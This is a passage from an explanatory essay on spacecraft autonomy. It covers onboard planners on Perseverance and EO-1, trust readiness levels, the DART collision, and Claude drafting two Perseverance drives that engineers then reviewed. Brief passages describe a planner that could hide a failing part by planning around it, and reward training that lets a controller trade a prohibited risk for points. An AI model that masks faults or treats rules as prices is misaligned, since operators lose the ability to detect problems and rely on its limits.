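The probability depends on which risks the model includes. The model accounts for uncertainty about solar activity, based on official US forecasts, and about how much each manoeuvre raises the orbit. It leaves out collision avoidance. It also leaves out any worsening of GRACE-FO's existing fuel leak, on the grounds that daily attitude control causes most of the leakage. Operators can repeat the calculation as conditions change, as Rommel and colleagues did for early 2025, when 1.5 kg of fuel remained. But if the Sun became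 more active than the forecasts allow for, the real risk could be well above δ while the calculated risk stayed below it.

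## What do operators oversee once they no longer write the commands?

Once an onboard planner is in use, operators oversee the goals and limits they send up and the record of how the spacecraft acted on them. They may still write many of the commands. Perseverance's team, for example, writes a command sequence for each activity much as before. The onboard planner replaces only the master sequence that started the activities at set times.

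Connell, Reich and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Planner on Mars2020 Ground Software*, show the same sol planned as a master sequence and as a file for the onboard planner. In the master sequence, the rover starts its remote observations at 11:54:30, its drive at 13:12:34 and its images of the new site at 15:19:50. In the planner's file, the observations should take about 53 minutes and have to fall between 11:30 and 13:30. The drive has to follow them, with warm motors and no radio pass under way, and the images have to follow the drive. An operator who approves this file approves every timetable that fits those rules, instead of the single timetable in the master sequence.

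| Step | Fixed command sequence | Goals for an onboard planner |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the work | The team cuts requests until the rest fit | The team ranks requests and may send more than will fit |
| Set limits | People apply the limits as they write the plan | People state the limits, and the planner applies them |
| Predict | One expected course of events | Many possible courses, some likelier than others |
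| Approve | The exact commands and times | The goals and rules |
| Review | Compare the data with the one prediction | Work out which plan ran and why, then compare it with similar predictions |

### One planning cycle at Neptune

From its 2020 to its 2023 financial year, JPL studied how people would work through these steps. *Operations for Autonomous Spacecraft* (Castano, Vaquero and colleagues, 2021) describes an imagined probe that orbits Neptune and repeatedly flies past its moon Triton. Signals would take hours each way, the radio link would carry little data, and each flyby would be short. Plumes on Triton might start or stop between flybys. In one of the study's eight scenarios, the probe's software detects a plume while the probe is mapping Triton, and the probe has to observe the plume while losing as little of the map as possible.

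The cycle starts when scientists set goals. They pick targets on a three-dimensional model of Triton and can make one goal depend on another, such as photographing a plume only if the onboard detector finds it still active. They also define how to measure progress. For example, if the mission needs to observe ten plumes, each one observed counts as 10%. A copy of the onboard planner running on the ground quickly checks whether the goals are compatible in the most likely case.

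Next, the team describes what could vary, such as the number of plumes, the length of an activity or the chance of a camera fault. In a method called Monte Carlo simulation, a computer picks a value for each of these, simulates the flyby with the planner in control, and repeats this many times with new values. Software then groups similar results and calculates the share of runs in each group. If too many runs come close to a power limit or miss an important target, the team changes the goals and repeats the simulation. When the team is satisfied, it approves the goals and sends them to the probe.

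After the flyby, operators have to work out what the software decided, why, and what state the spacecraft and its surroundings are in. *A Knowledge Engineering Framework for Mission Operations of Increasingly Autonomous Spacecraft* (Vaquero, Rossi et al., 2022) suggests discarding the simulations that no longer apply, such as every run without a plume if the probe found one. *Operations for Autonomy* (Rossi, Verma et al., 2023) gives a simple example of explaining a decision. The scientists wanted magnetic measurements and several plume images, but the image storage filled up, so the probe skipped the remaining images and took more magnetic data.

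Explaining why nothing happened is harder. If the probe detects no plume, there may have been none, or someone may have set the detector's threshold too high. The link can't carry every image to Earth for checking, so the JPL team's software compares how well each explanation fits all the data received so far.

Here is a simplified version with invented numbers. Scientists expect a plume on 30% of passes, and a working detector finds 80% of plumes, so it should report one on 24% of passes. Engineers think there is a 5% chance that the detector is badly set and will never report anything. After ten passes without a report, the chance that it is badly set has risen to

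*0.05 ÷ (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.76¹⁰) ≈ 0.45*

At 45%, the detector is worth checking. But if plumes appear on only 5% of passes, the same ten passes raise the chance to just 7%. Nobody knows how common plumes on Triton are, so the explanation is only as reliable as the scientists' guess.

### Six testers, three days

Castano and colleagues tested the process with six people over three days. Four worked on JPL flight projects, and two belonged to the study team and already knew the scenario. The tools were mock-ups, which a facilitator clicked through at the participants' request. The participants learned of an unexpected plume and planned a follow-up that conflicted with their existing plan. In the scenario, the probe reported that it had found and photographed the plume, but that a camera reset afterwards had left it able to image only the less important of the features already in the plan.

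The participants completed their tasks. They ranked all their goals and argued about probabilities, whereas a team writing a fixed sequence would have argued about what to cut. Adding the new plume lowered the chance of one scientist's observation from almost 100% to 70%. The scientist felt that this compromised the observation, even though it would probably still happen, and the group discussed ways to relax the plan without using autonomy. The scientist later said they would have pushed harder had they known that the original plumes were very important and that the probe could not image them again. The group had evidently ranked its goals without first establishing these facts, which should have determined the order.

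The timing of the predictions also mattered. The participants saw a rough forecast first and only later the full results from 10,000 simulated cases, which showed a 2% chance of making all three of the observations they wanted. One scientist complained that a team could spend a month arguing about which observation to give up before learning this. The group would still have needed to set priorities, but learning of the 2% chance earlier might have prompted it to look for a plan with better odds. Some scientists also found the probabilities somewhat arbitrary, because they came from models of poorly understood places.

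After the flyby, when some data was missing, the groups of simulations helped the operators work out what the planner had probably done. This worked with one simple plan. Castano and colleagues expected a more complicated plan to produce 20 or more groups, and they had not yet found a good way to form them.

The test is reasonable evidence that experienced people can follow the process. It did not measure whether they would catch a bad decision by the planner, which would have been hard to measure with six participants and prepared results. A later paper, *Operating Deep Space Autonomous Spacecraft* (Castano, Rossi and colleagues, 2023), describes a simulation that covered several flybys, again with mock-ups, and concludes that it largely validated the tools.

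### Goals that take shape in meetings

Negotiation of this kind is a normal part of operating a Mars rover. Chan, Argueta and colleagues (2021), in *Human-Computer Interaction Glow Up*, interviewed ten people who had worked on Curiosity, six of whom had also worked on Perseverance. Much of the work they described was coordination between people: keeping colleagues up to date, translating between scientists and engineers, and narrowing the options before a deadline. Translating came up most often, in about 40% of the quotations the researchers collected. One interviewee followed four video calls at once to make sure each group heard what it needed from the others. The missions added several of these coordinating roles months after operations began, when the need became obvious.

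Chan and colleagues found that scientists start the day with a rough idea of what is possible and work out what they want by comparing plans and talking to each other. They contrast this with a common assumption in automated planning research that people can state their goals completely before planning starts.

An onboard planner has only the goals and rules it receives. Suppose a team ranks rock A above rock B because it expects the rover to pass B again next week. If the route changes and the rover will never return to B, then B should probably come first. Someone would probably point this out in a meeting, but the planner has the ranking without the reason for it, so it will still put A first. Missions seldom write down how their goals relate to each other, because the team works this out in discussion (Vaquero et al.).

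Hazelrig and colleagues, who worked on Perseverance's planner, are less worried. In their experience, users already know what they want, and the challenge is getting them to say so early. The disagreement probably comes partly from the planners' different jobs. Perseverance's team finishes negotiating before the uplink, and the onboard planner then mostly decides when things happen. The Neptune probe would have to choose between scientists' goals when it would take hours to reach anyone who could explain them. Repeated simulation shows people the consequences of their ranking before they approve it, but it can't reveal a reason that nobody has put into the model.

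Nine of the ten people interviewed worked at JPL, and they described rovers for which people on the ground still timed the plans. The interviews are good evidence of how a team arrives at a plan, but not of how well the same team would instruct an onboard planner.

### What Perseverance's team needed

More than 150 people trained on Perseverance's onboard planner in July 2023. According to Waldram, the training had seven live sessions, with over ten hours of material on planning, uplink, downlink and anomalies. From February to May, the developers had also met weekly with the instrument teams to work through the changes.

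JPL created a temporary specialist role, the Onboard Planner (OBP) Chair. The chair worked on both uplink and downlink, explained how the planner behaved, checked the new files and prepared a record of what the rover had done. After about six months, other engineers took over these duties. The Neptune study recommended a similar role, the autonomy engineer, for future missions. Perseverance's experience suggests that a planner with a narrow job may need such a person only while the team is learning.

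The team also relied on several tools, which Connell and colleagues describe:

- **Crosscheck** shows the steps of the ground scheduler and explains why an activity did not fit. MAPGEN's users had lacked a usable explanation of this kind.
- **SSim** runs a plan through software based on the rover's own, using predicted temperatures and battery charge.
- **SP Dashboard**, which was new, shows how the onboard schedule changed during the sol.
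- **AutoRML**, also new, rewrites the team's plan with the times at which things really happened.

Engineers needed AutoRML because the approved plan was no longer a good enough record of the sol. When activities had fixed times, engineers could check the plan to see what the rover had been doing at noon. Now they need the rewritten plan to estimate how much power the rover used and to set the starting conditions for the next simulation.

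Scientists needed reassurance as well as training. JPL told them that the planner could adjust times, but that they still controlled the content of their activities and when each was allowed to happen. This was true, though the planner can also leave out an activity that doesn't fit. To respect the permitted times, JPL at first let a block of several observations run only when all their permitted windows overlapped. The science teams found this too strict and accepted a looser rule that should respect their wishes 99% of the time. Connell and colleagues write that agreeing on the new process and earning trust in it was often harder than building the software.

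Before each uplink, Perseverance's operators simulate the most likely case and approve the plan, then deal with problems when they occur. Hazelrig and colleagues explain that JPL originally meant to simulate a wide range of outcomes and prevent the bad ones. Simulating the most likely case is usually enough because the rules limit how far the rover can depart from what the team expects. For example, cameras work mostly in daylight, and instruments that share the arm can't run at the same time. The team also doesn't give the rover alternative plans for a sol, so the rover won't drill when the team planned a drive.

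### Can limits and review replace approval of each action?

Even with a fixed sequence, operators don't control the spacecraft at the moment it acts. They approve each command hours or days beforehand, and for Mars missions they learn the result only after the next downlink. With an onboard planner, they no longer know in advance which permitted actions the spacecraft will take, or when. Limits and later review can make up for this if every permitted plan is acceptable and the team can correct a poor one in time to matter.

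Perseverance comes close to meeting both conditions. People write each activity and set its permitted times, and a rover in trouble can usually stop and wait. But Castano and colleagues point out in their 2021 paper that a probe flying past Neptune's moon Triton can't stop. If it ranks its targets badly, operators can't repeat the flyby, even if they can fully explain the mistake afterwards. Prediction before the uplink therefore matters far more at Neptune than on Mars, although scientists know less about what the probe will find there.

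Operators can detect problems too late in either place. In their 2023 paper, Castano and colleagues warn that an onboard planner can hide a weakening part of the spacecraft by planning around it. On Perseverance, for example, an arm heater ran almost 30 minutes late. If commands had run at fixed times, engineers would have had a fault to investigate, but a planner that waits for the heater could hide that it is slowly failing. This is a reasonable prediction, but the paper doesn't document such a failure. On EO-1, however, operators did notice a problem late, after the planner had deleted 11 scenes.

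To find such problems, operators have to look at how the parts performed, even when the plan succeeded. They need suitable data to do this, but a distant probe has to send the record of its planner's decisions over the same narrow link as its science data. Rossi and colleagues found that engineers can still check much of the spacecraft's health in the usual way once they know which activities ran.

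The evidence on loss of skill is thin. Perseverance's operators still write command sequences, so they keep practising that skill. They get much less practice at scheduling a whole sol with fixed times and margins, and people who joined after October 2023 may rarely have done it. Hazelrig and colleagues describe a dependence on a few experts but do not report a decline in anyone's ability. They say that nobody could stand in for the small systems engineering team, and that the planner's developers stayed on the project and were available to help after their development work ended.

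Some operating knowledge may also exist only in training. In *Adjustable Autonomy with NASA Procedures*, Schreckenghost, Bonasso and colleagues converted two procedures for the International Space Station's power system into a form that software could run. The written procedures often left out the conditions to check before or after a step, because astronauts and flight controllers learned them in training. Automating a procedure forces engineers to write this knowledge down, which could help preserve it. But if they miss something and people then stop training on the manual version, both the software and its operators will lack it.

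Their system also made it easy to return to manual work. Each step could contain instructions for both a person and the software. Before running a procedure, an operator could set each step to manual, automatic, or automatic with consent, without having the procedure certified again. The team tested this on a simulated power fault, once with every step manual and once with some steps automatic. Consent for each step suits a crewed station better than a distant rover, which would have to wait for approval from Earth.

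Perseverance's team can switch the whole rover back to fixed times. The team practised switching in both directions in August 2023, two months before the planner took over, and the ground software kept the old functions. The team also gets occasional practice in real operations, because it still uses fixed times in safe mode and during software updates. This is good evidence that the old method still works, but it doesn't show how quickly the team could return to it for weeks of normal science if the planner failed without warning.

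## How is trust earned, and when should planning stay on the ground?

Trust is people's willingness to rely on a system, and trustworthiness is how much the system deserves that trust. In *Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels*, Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues (2022) judge trustworthiness by a system's real competence, given how much authority it has and the possible consequences of its mistakes. By that measure, the same software could be trustworthy enough to decide when a rover sleeps but not to steer one satellite toward another.

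People can trust a poor system or refuse to use a good one. According to research reviewed by Hobbs and colleagues, people often assume at first that a machine is perfect, then lose trust quickly when it makes an error. Pilots have switched off critical alarms that gave too many false warnings. Operators with too much to do tend to rely on an automated aid even if they don't trust it. Little of this research involved spacecraft, but a flight team under time pressure could easily behave the same way.

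Mission managers have mostly erred on the side of distrusting autonomous software. In *Trusted Autonomy for Space Flight Systems*, Freed finds this understandable because the software's decisions are hard to inspect, and because it is usually either research code or custom-built for one mission, so its first real use is on an expensive spacecraft. Few spacecraft planning systems have had what Freed suggests is the best source of trust, a long history of use by many different people, which exposes faults and trains future operators.

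### Too little testing, too little trust

Autonomous systems have had too little testing for people to trust them, so people are reluctant to allow the testing that could build trust. *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* (Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues, 2026) calls this circular problem the trust gap and proposes a series of increasingly realistic tests to address it. Earlier missions had already found several ways to start building a track record.

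One way to earn trust is to wait until a spacecraft has done its main job, when managers will accept more risk. AEGIS, the software that picks rocks for Perseverance's laser, was first sent to the rover Opportunity almost six years after that rover landed. Another way is shadow mode, in which software makes decisions on live data but does not carry them out. Opportunity's team let AEGIS work through more and more of the steps in planning an observation before allowing it to take one. A third way is to use the same logic on the ground first. Perseverance's operators had worked with a ground version of its scheduler since landing, which made the onboard version more familiar to them.

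*Challenges and Opportunities for Autonomous Systems in Space* (Frost, 2011) recommends carrying autonomy software on many missions as a secondary experiment. Frost also warns that managers' worries about complexity and cost affect decisions even when they don't reflect a mission's real requirements, so good test results may not be enough to persuade them.

Shadow mode also has a technical limit, because it can show that a decision looked right but not what would have followed from it. If software fires a thruster, the spacecraft moves, and the next decision starts from a new position. An error that grows through repeated corrections may appear only when the software is in control.

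### Separate levels for technology and trust

NASA has long graded new technology on a scale from 1 (a basic principle) to 9 (proven in flight). In 2022 Hobbs and colleagues adapted this scale to autonomy and added a second scale for trust. Their group came from a partnership of NASA, the US Space Force and the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs American spy satellites.

| Level | Technology: state of development | Trust: who finds the performance acceptable |
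|---|---|---|
| 1 | An idea without code | The designer, as a concept |
| 2 | Research code in simplified simulations | The designer, who can also follow how it works |
| 3 | Early prototypes in basic simulations | A tester |
| 4 | A full prototype in a simulation slower or faster than real time | A tester, in many conditions, including some likely to cause errors |
| 5 | Real-time tests with highly realistic inputs | An operator, in simulation |
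| 6 | Flight-standard code on suitable hardware | An operator, in a relevant environment |
| 7 | A demonstration in the final environment or a close imitation | An operator, in real operating conditions |
| 8 | A complete system that has passed its formal tests | An operator, in many conditions, including some known to cause errors |
| 9 | Successful use by several programmes | All operators, in the same range of conditions |

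From level 2 upward, the trust scale also requires the person to understand the system's behaviour. A project should advance on both scales together, so that people don't place too much trust in immature software or underuse mature software because they distrust it.

The trust scale records whether people accept a system, and they may accept a faulty one that has not failed yet. On the technology scale, level 6 requires code that meets all flight standards, but the entry for level 7 describes early prototypes in the same words as level 3, which looks like a copying mistake. The scale also has no rule for software changes. Under a machine learning scale that Hobbs and colleagues summarise, a changed system returns to level 7, and the technology scale could use a similar rule.

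They illustrate the levels with an imagined docking mission, call the levels a starting point, and ask for reports from anyone who tries them. They do not test whether systems with higher levels fail less often.

### Certifying a robot on the Moon

Dickinson, Grouchy and colleagues (2025), in *A Method for Lunar Surface Autonomy Certification*, use the trust levels in a plan for machines that would build things on the Moon. Control passes from people to software in four phases:

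- **Phase 0:** Engineers build the machine and test it on Earth, partly in simulation.
- **Phase I:** People on Earth drive the machine while the software watches, warns and makes suggestions.
- **Phase II:** The software takes over the same tasks at the same site, and people approve its plans and can stop it.
- **Phase III:** The software works without approval, and people check on it from time to time.

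Repeating the tasks at the same site lets the team compare the software's results directly with those of human operators. Each phase ends when every task has succeeded an agreed number of times. The team starts with single movements, such as gripping a handle, and then combines them. If the software or the surroundings change, the affected tasks need new trials. For example, a second rover nearby might affect how the first one drives but not how its arm works.

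The number of trials depends on what a failure could damage. For a proposed demonstration with a robotic arm on a lander, Dickinson and colleagues set a minimum of ten for most tasks. If each trial has the same chance *p* of failing, the chance of ten successes in a row is

*(1 − p)¹⁰*

An arm that fails 26% of the time still has about a 5% chance of completing ten trials without a failure. Ten perfect trials therefore cannot rule out, with 95% confidence, that the arm fails a quarter of the time. To support the 99.7% success rate mentioned as a possible standard, a team would need about 1,000 trials without a failure.

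The paper's own confidence estimates look better, but they measure how precisely the trials determine the arm's average positioning error, not how often the arm fails. They also appear to contain a mistake. The paper assumes an error of 0.1%, but its margins of 0.7% after ten trials and 0.2% after 100 fit a typical error of 1%.

Ten trials may still be reasonable for this demonstration, because the arm would be fixed to a lander that had finished its main mission, with no astronauts nearby. But the method takes its statistical approach from self-driving cars, and Waymo had 56.7 million driverless miles to analyse by January 2025. A lunar robot will not have comparable data for a long time. The demonstration has not flown, so the phases, like the trust levels, have not been shown to predict safe performance.

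### DART and the missing command link

In April 2005 NASA launched DART, a spacecraft designed to approach an old military satellite called MUBLCOM without help from the ground. NASA's *Overview of the DART Mishap Investigation Results* reports that the first eight hours went to plan, although operators noticed something odd about the navigation. DART then began using far too much propellant. The operators could not intervene because its designers had given it no means of receiving commands, which they thought suited a demonstration of autonomy. DART collided with MUBLCOM less than 11 hours into its 24-hour mission.

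The trouble began with a satellite navigation receiver whose speed readings were wrong by about 0.6 metres per second. Left uncorrected for three minutes, an error of that size shifts the calculated position by

*0.6 × 180 = 108 metres*

About every three minutes, the calculated and measured positions disagreed too much, so the software started again from the receiver's readings, including the wrong speed. Shortly before launch, the team had lowered the gain, a setting that controlled how strongly new measurements corrected the calculation. With the original setting, the cycle would have stopped. Instead, DART kept firing its thrusters to correct errors that were partly in its own calculations.

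DART had to pass through an imaginary sphere, 6.3 metres in radius and 200 metres behind the MUBLCOM satellite, before it would start measuring its distance from the satellite with a more accurate sensor. It missed the sphere by less than two metres. It could still steer toward MUBLCOM but could not measure the distance. When it hit the satellite, DART was approaching at 1.5 metres per second, but its software calculated that it was 130 metres away and retreating. The collision-avoidance software used the same wrong data, so it reacted too late to prevent the impact.

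| Cause | Was it due to autonomy? |
|---|---|
| The team never installed a fix for the known speed error | No |
| The simulator assumed that the speed readings were perfect | No |
| Nobody properly tested the late change to the gain | No |
| Collision avoidance relied on the main navigation data | No, but the flaw is more dangerous when nobody can step in |
| The accurate distance sensor depended on reaching one small sphere | Partly, because the software had no other way to proceed |
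| The spacecraft could not receive commands | Yes, by choice |

Most of these root causes are ordinary faults in design, testing and management. NASA's overview does not list the missing command link among them. But DART began its close approach about eight hours into its mission and hit MUBLCOM nearly three hours later, so with a link, operators might have had time to command it to move away.

DART also had no planner of the kind that flew on Deep Space 1 or EO-1. Its software was adapted from a launch rocket and mostly followed a timed sequence of fixed commands. The investigators found that it could not adjust to unexpected inputs, and nobody on the ground could change its plan. DART is therefore weak evidence about the safety of onboard planning.

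Both spacecraft survived, and MUBLCOM resumed operating after an automatic reset. NASA withheld the full investigation report because of export controls. This is a common difficulty. Jones, Stafford and colleagues found in *Recommendations to Advance Space Trusted Autonomy* that barriers to sharing information about anomalies were holding back the development of autonomous systems.

### Orbital Express and its approval points

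Two years later, Orbital Express, the satellite-servicing mission that used ASPEN on the ground, attempted similar approaches. *Orbital Express Advanced Video Guidance Sensor*, by Howard, Heaton and colleagues, reports that the mission used the same type of close-range sensor as DART and in May 2007 completed the first fully autonomous rendezvous and capture by an American mission.

The flight team gave up its approvals gradually. The servicing spacecraft, ASTRO, stopped at set points and waited for the ground's authority to proceed. Dickinson and colleagues describe four levels:

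1. ASTRO waited for approval between every two scripted commands. It used this level for its first transfers of fuel and a battery to the other satellite, NextSat.
2. Later transfers in the first scenario had fewer approval points.
3. Transfers in the second and seventh scenarios had fewer still.
4. ASTRO worked without approval points while the ground only watched. It flew around NextSat and captured it this way in the fifth scenario, and completed the whole of the eighth and last scenario without intervention.

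The need for approval depended on the task. The fifth scenario included a capture with no approval points, but transfers in the seventh still had them. Before the riskier operations, the arm moved toward NextSat without gripping it so that operators could compare its motion with simulations.

In mid-May, a problem with a sensor computer interrupted a test during one of the separations. According to Aerospace Manufacturing and Design's *Boeing's Orbital Express System Performs an Industry First* (2007), onboard software moved the spacecraft to a safe position until the team could bring the two back together. The team resolved the problem before the next separation. A summary by Boeing, which built ASTRO, lists both autonomous and ground-commanded aborts, so people could intervene even when their approval was not required.

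*Orbital Express program summary and mission overview* (2008) reports that the mission met all its success criteria. The programme set and judged those criteria itself, and the account of the approval levels comes partly from employees of MDA Space, which supplied the robotic arm. The contrast with DART is still useful because DART's plan also included pauses near its target, and an approval point at one of them would have given operators a chance to act on the navigation and propellant problems they had already seen. But Orbital Express also differed from DART in other ways, including its sensors and rehearsals, so its success cannot be credited to the approval points alone.

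Approval points can also become a formality. On the International Space Station, an onboard computer that helps run the robotic arms needs frequent authorization to proceed. Dickinson and colleagues report that this has raised the risk that operators will become complacent. Orbital Express avoided some of that risk by removing approvals as the evidence accumulated.

### Functions that belong on Earth

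A function can stay on the ground if people or ground software have plenty of time to respond. For example, EO-1's orbit calculation could stay on the ground because Goddard's daily prediction was accurate enough and a few hours' delay usually did no harm.

The ground may also have better data or more computing power. Goddard already had working software for managing EO-1's reaction wheels, so moving that calculation on board would have used the satellite's scarce computing time on a result the ground could already supply. Keeping it on the ground, however, limited the onboard software's ability to choose new targets.

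Rarely used functions are also poor candidates for onboard planning. Scheduling images every day soon gives a planner a track record, but planning two orbit-raising burns a year does not. A mistake with the engine could be far more serious, too. EO-1's onboard software never took over orbit burns.

Finally, verification may cost more than the function saves. Dickinson and colleagues compare two tools for the space station's robotic arms. One, a planning program on the ground, paid for itself within 18 months. The other, the onboard computer mentioned above, counts as flight software, so certified flight controllers have to check every script it produces in a detailed simulator. It has cost more to develop, test, learn and use than the ground program, although it is valuable for repetitive jobs such as powering up the arms. JPL made a similar judgement when it left some abilities of Perseverance's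 planner switched off.

If saving work is the only benefit, moving a function on board is worthwhile when

*number of uses × hours saved per use > hours needed to build, verify and maintain it*

Suppose moving a function onboard would take 2,000 hours of work and save four hours per use on a five-year mission. If the function is used once a month, the move would save only 240 hours, so it should stay on the ground, but daily use would save about 7,300 hours and make the move worthwhile. The calculation changes if the onboard version can do something the ground cannot, such as observe an eruption before it ends. Freed adds that automating part of a job can take more work than it saves, because the largest savings may come only when people no longer have to be involved.

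### Ground control can lose a spacecraft too

Keeping a function on Earth carries risks beyond delay and old data, because people can send the wrong commands.

NASA lost Mars Global Surveyor, an orbiter launched in 1996, after such a mistake. In June 2006 operators tried to update the settings for its antenna but sent the data to the wrong addresses in the spacecraft's memory. The error did no obvious harm for five months. In November, after a routine command to move the solar panels, the spacecraft reported a series of alarms and then stopped transmitting. NASA's review board concluded in 2007 that the spacecraft had probably turned one battery toward the Sun, which overheated it and led both batteries to run down. The wrong antenna setting kept the spacecraft from reporting its condition. The operators had followed their procedures, which were not good enough to catch the error.

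Onboard software contributed to the loss, because the orbiter's automatic safety response did not check whether its new position would overheat anything. An onboard planner would probably not have saved the orbiter, since operators have to update a planner's settings in the same way. The case shows that ground control has its own risks, which a team needs to examine along with those of onboard planning.

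### A decision procedure for one function

The decision is easier for a narrow function, such as choosing when a camera heater starts, than for planning as a whole. A mission team could work through these steps:

1. Write down what the function may change and the worst thing it could do.
2. Compare the time available for a response with the time the ground needs, including the wait for contact. If the ground is fast enough, or better ground software would make it so, leave the function there.
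3. Check that the spacecraft has the data and computing power to do the job. If it lacks only a calculation, the ground may be able to send the answer as a table.
4. Compare the expected benefit with the cost of verification, and compare the risks of the onboard version with those of the ground method.
5. Provide a way to stop the function, and protection that does not rely on the same data. After DART, NASA's investigators recommended that future rendezvous spacecraft have a collision sensor separate from the main navigation sensors.
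6. Start in shadow mode, then let the software act with approval, and later without it. Before each stage, agree how many trials are needed and how many may fail.

After each stage, the team can move the function forward, hold it where it is or move it back:

| | Move forward | Hold | Move back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trials | It has passed the agreed number | It is doing well, but there are too few trials | It exceeds its limits or fails too often |
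| Anomalies | The team can explain them all | The team is investigating a harmless one | An unexplained one could endanger the spacecraft |
| Software and surroundings | They match the trials | A change is coming | They have changed in ways the trials did not cover |
| Protection | It has worked in a test | It is untested | It has failed or lost its data |
| Operators | They can explain its decisions and take over | They need more practice | They can no longer tell what it is doing |

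A function should move forward only when every condition in the first column holds, and any condition in the last column is enough reason to move it back. The team should also repeat the first step when the stakes rise. DART began as a cheap, risky experiment and became a prominent part of NASA's exploration plans, but its design and testing did not improve to match.

The team could move a function back without returning all of it to Earth, by restoring approval points, narrowing the limits or returning to shadow mode while it investigates. For this to work, the spacecraft has to wait safely, receive commands and report enough about its condition. Frost points out that people who suddenly have to take over from an autonomous system may spend a long time working out what state the spacecraft is in and how it got there.

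## Do the same stages work for learned models?

A learned model can move from the ground to a spacecraft in the same stages as earlier planners, but engineers have to rely more on tests and separate safety software because they can't read its rules. People had written down every constraint in EO-1's planner. When one rule blocked valid radio contacts, the team found and deleted it. A learned model is a large set of numbers that a training program has adjusted until the model's outputs score well, and it may contain no explicit list of constraints to inspect or correct.

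Many learned controllers come from reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions in a simulator and a reward function scores the results. In their 2026 testing framework, Hobbs and colleagues write that training takes thousands to millions of simulations. The finished neural network usually has between two and six hidden layers, each with 32 to 512 nodes. At the upper end, the links between the hidden layers alone hold about 1.3 million numbers:

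*5 × 512 × 512 = 1,310,720*

Engineers can print all these numbers, but no single number stands for a rule such as "keep the cover closed near the Sun".

Training can also turn a prohibition into a price. Suppose the designers of a camera controller give it one point for each image and take away 50 points if it exposes the camera to the Sun. If an image carries a 1% risk of exposure, the expected score for taking it is

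*1 − 0.01 × 50 = 0.5*

This is better than the zero points for doing nothing, so training favours taking the image. A planner with a written constraint would not take it. A larger penalty makes the controller more cautious, but a large enough expected reward can still outweigh it.

One advantage of small networks over planners is predictability. A trained network normally stays fixed, gives the same output for the same input and does the same number of calculations each time, so engineers can predict how long it will take. By contrast, JPL had to prove that Perseverance's scheduler would always finish. Large language models are less predictable than small networks because their answers vary in length and are usually generated with some randomness.

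### Claude plans two drives

In December 2025, JPL used Anthropic's language model Claude as a ground planner for the Perseverance rover. Claude chose the waypoints for two drives. A waypoint is a fixed location where the rover starts a new set of instructions. Human rover planners normally choose the waypoints, usually no more than 100 metres apart.

According to JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026), Claude used images from HiRISE, a high-resolution camera on a Mars orbiter, and slope data from elevation models. It identified features such as bedrock, boulder fields and sand ripples, then produced a continuous path with waypoints. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* adds that JPL's engineers supplied data and experience from years of driving the rover. Claude built the path from ten-metre segments, reviewed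 and revised it, and wrote the commands in Rover Markup Language, a format JPL developed for Spirit and Opportunity.

JPL then ran the commands through its digital twin, a virtual copy of the rover, and checked more than 500,000 telemetry variables before sending the commands to Mars. Engineers also reviewed the routes and made changes that Anthropic calls minor. In one narrow corridor, images from the rover's own cameras, which Claude had not received, showed the sand ripples on both sides more clearly, so the drivers divided that part of the route more precisely.

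According to JPL's announcement, Claude used the same imagery and data as human planners and created the route without their input. But by Anthropic's account, the planners had extra images and used them to correct the route, so it is more accurate to say that Claude drafted the routes and people edited them.

Perseverance drove 210 metres on 8 December and 246 metres on 10 December. The second drive took two and a half hours at about 98 metres an hour, close to the rover's average of 93 in its standard autonomous mode.

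The rover still chose its exact path. JPL's *Visualizing Perseverance's AI-Planned Drive on Mars* uses data from the second drive to show how the rover mapped the height of the ground ahead and compared possible paths from moment to moment. AutoNav, the rover's navigation software, only has the view from the rover and can't plan far ahead. Claude had a map of the whole route but no close-up images.

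### What can two drives show?

The drives show that a general-purpose language model can turn orbital images into a route that passes JPL's checks after light editing. There were too few drives to establish how often its routes would be wrong, and the ten trials proposed for a lunar robotic arm have the same limitation. A method that fails three times in four would still succeed twice in a row about 6% of the time.

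It is also hard to say how much of the success was due to Claude. If a segment had led toward a rock, the simulation might have exposed the problem, a driver might have moved the waypoint, or AutoNav might have steered around the rock. In each case the drive would have looked just as successful. A better test would count the corrections drivers make to Claude's routes before uplink and compare them with those they make to each other's routes.

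The two drives covered about 1% of the distance that Perseverance had driven by then, so the rover crossed only a small sample of Martian terrain. Orbital images can also mislead both people and models about how firm the ground is. Human planners had expected an easy climb on Summerland Trail, for example. At another sandy site, Midtoya, Maimone and colleagues report that the wheels slipped by more than 94% on slopes of about 20 degrees, so the rover advanced less than six metres for every 100 metres its wheels turned. The scientists gave up on reaching the bedrock there.

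A model trained on driving records might predict slip better. *Learning to Drive on Mars* (2026) presents data from about 500 sols of Perseverance's driving, linking stereo images to the tilt and slip the rover then experienced. A terrain model trained only on this data ran without further training on a rover on Earth with similar weight and mobility, but it has not been used on Mars.

JPL's engineers estimate that Claude will halve the time needed to plan a route. The company that sells the model reported this forecast. Two drives that received unusual preparation and attention would be a poor basis for measuring the time saved.

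There is little sign of regular use so far. Loupia (2026), in *Le rover Perseverance roule désormais presque seul sur Mars*, reported in August that NASA was testing a new AI tool for preparing the rover's routes, which may be the same project or a successor. As of early December 2026, neither JPL nor Anthropic appears to have announced another Claude-planned drive. Demand for such a tool could grow, however. In February 2026 Perseverance corrected its position estimate by matching its images to an orbital map. Maimone and colleagues expect this ability to allow drives of a kilometre or more in a single plan, which would require much longer routes.

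### A language model that explains the plan

Another option is to keep a conventional planner and use a language model only to explain its results. *Large Language Model Explainability for Planning Lunar Rover Trajectories under Uncertainty* (Ho, Adang and colleagues, 2026) tried this with a simulated rover based on VIPER, a NASA lunar rover. The rover has 24 hours to drill at three sites, survey at least 190 metres of ground and reach an exit point. Each drilling takes 5.5 hours, which leaves 7.5 hours for everything else. The planner compares all 720 possible routes through three of the ten candidate sites, counting each order of visits separately, then simulates many drives at different speeds.

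Scientists can ask the language model what would happen if, for example, the rover visited the sites in another order. The model runs the planner again with that change and describes the result. It can't override the planner, and its instructions require every factual claim to come from the planner, another approved tool or the scientist's question.

In tests, 90.9% of the answers were faithful to the planner's output, far more than when the same model had no tools. MAPGEN's users had badly needed explanations of this kind, but a wrong explanation could lead a reviewer to approve a plan for a false reason. This design still protects the rover better than one where the language model writes the route, because a wrong answer has no effect unless a person acts on it.

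### From simulation to orbit

For learned models that control a spacecraft directly, Hobbs and colleagues propose a series of tests that adds a little more of the real spacecraft each time:

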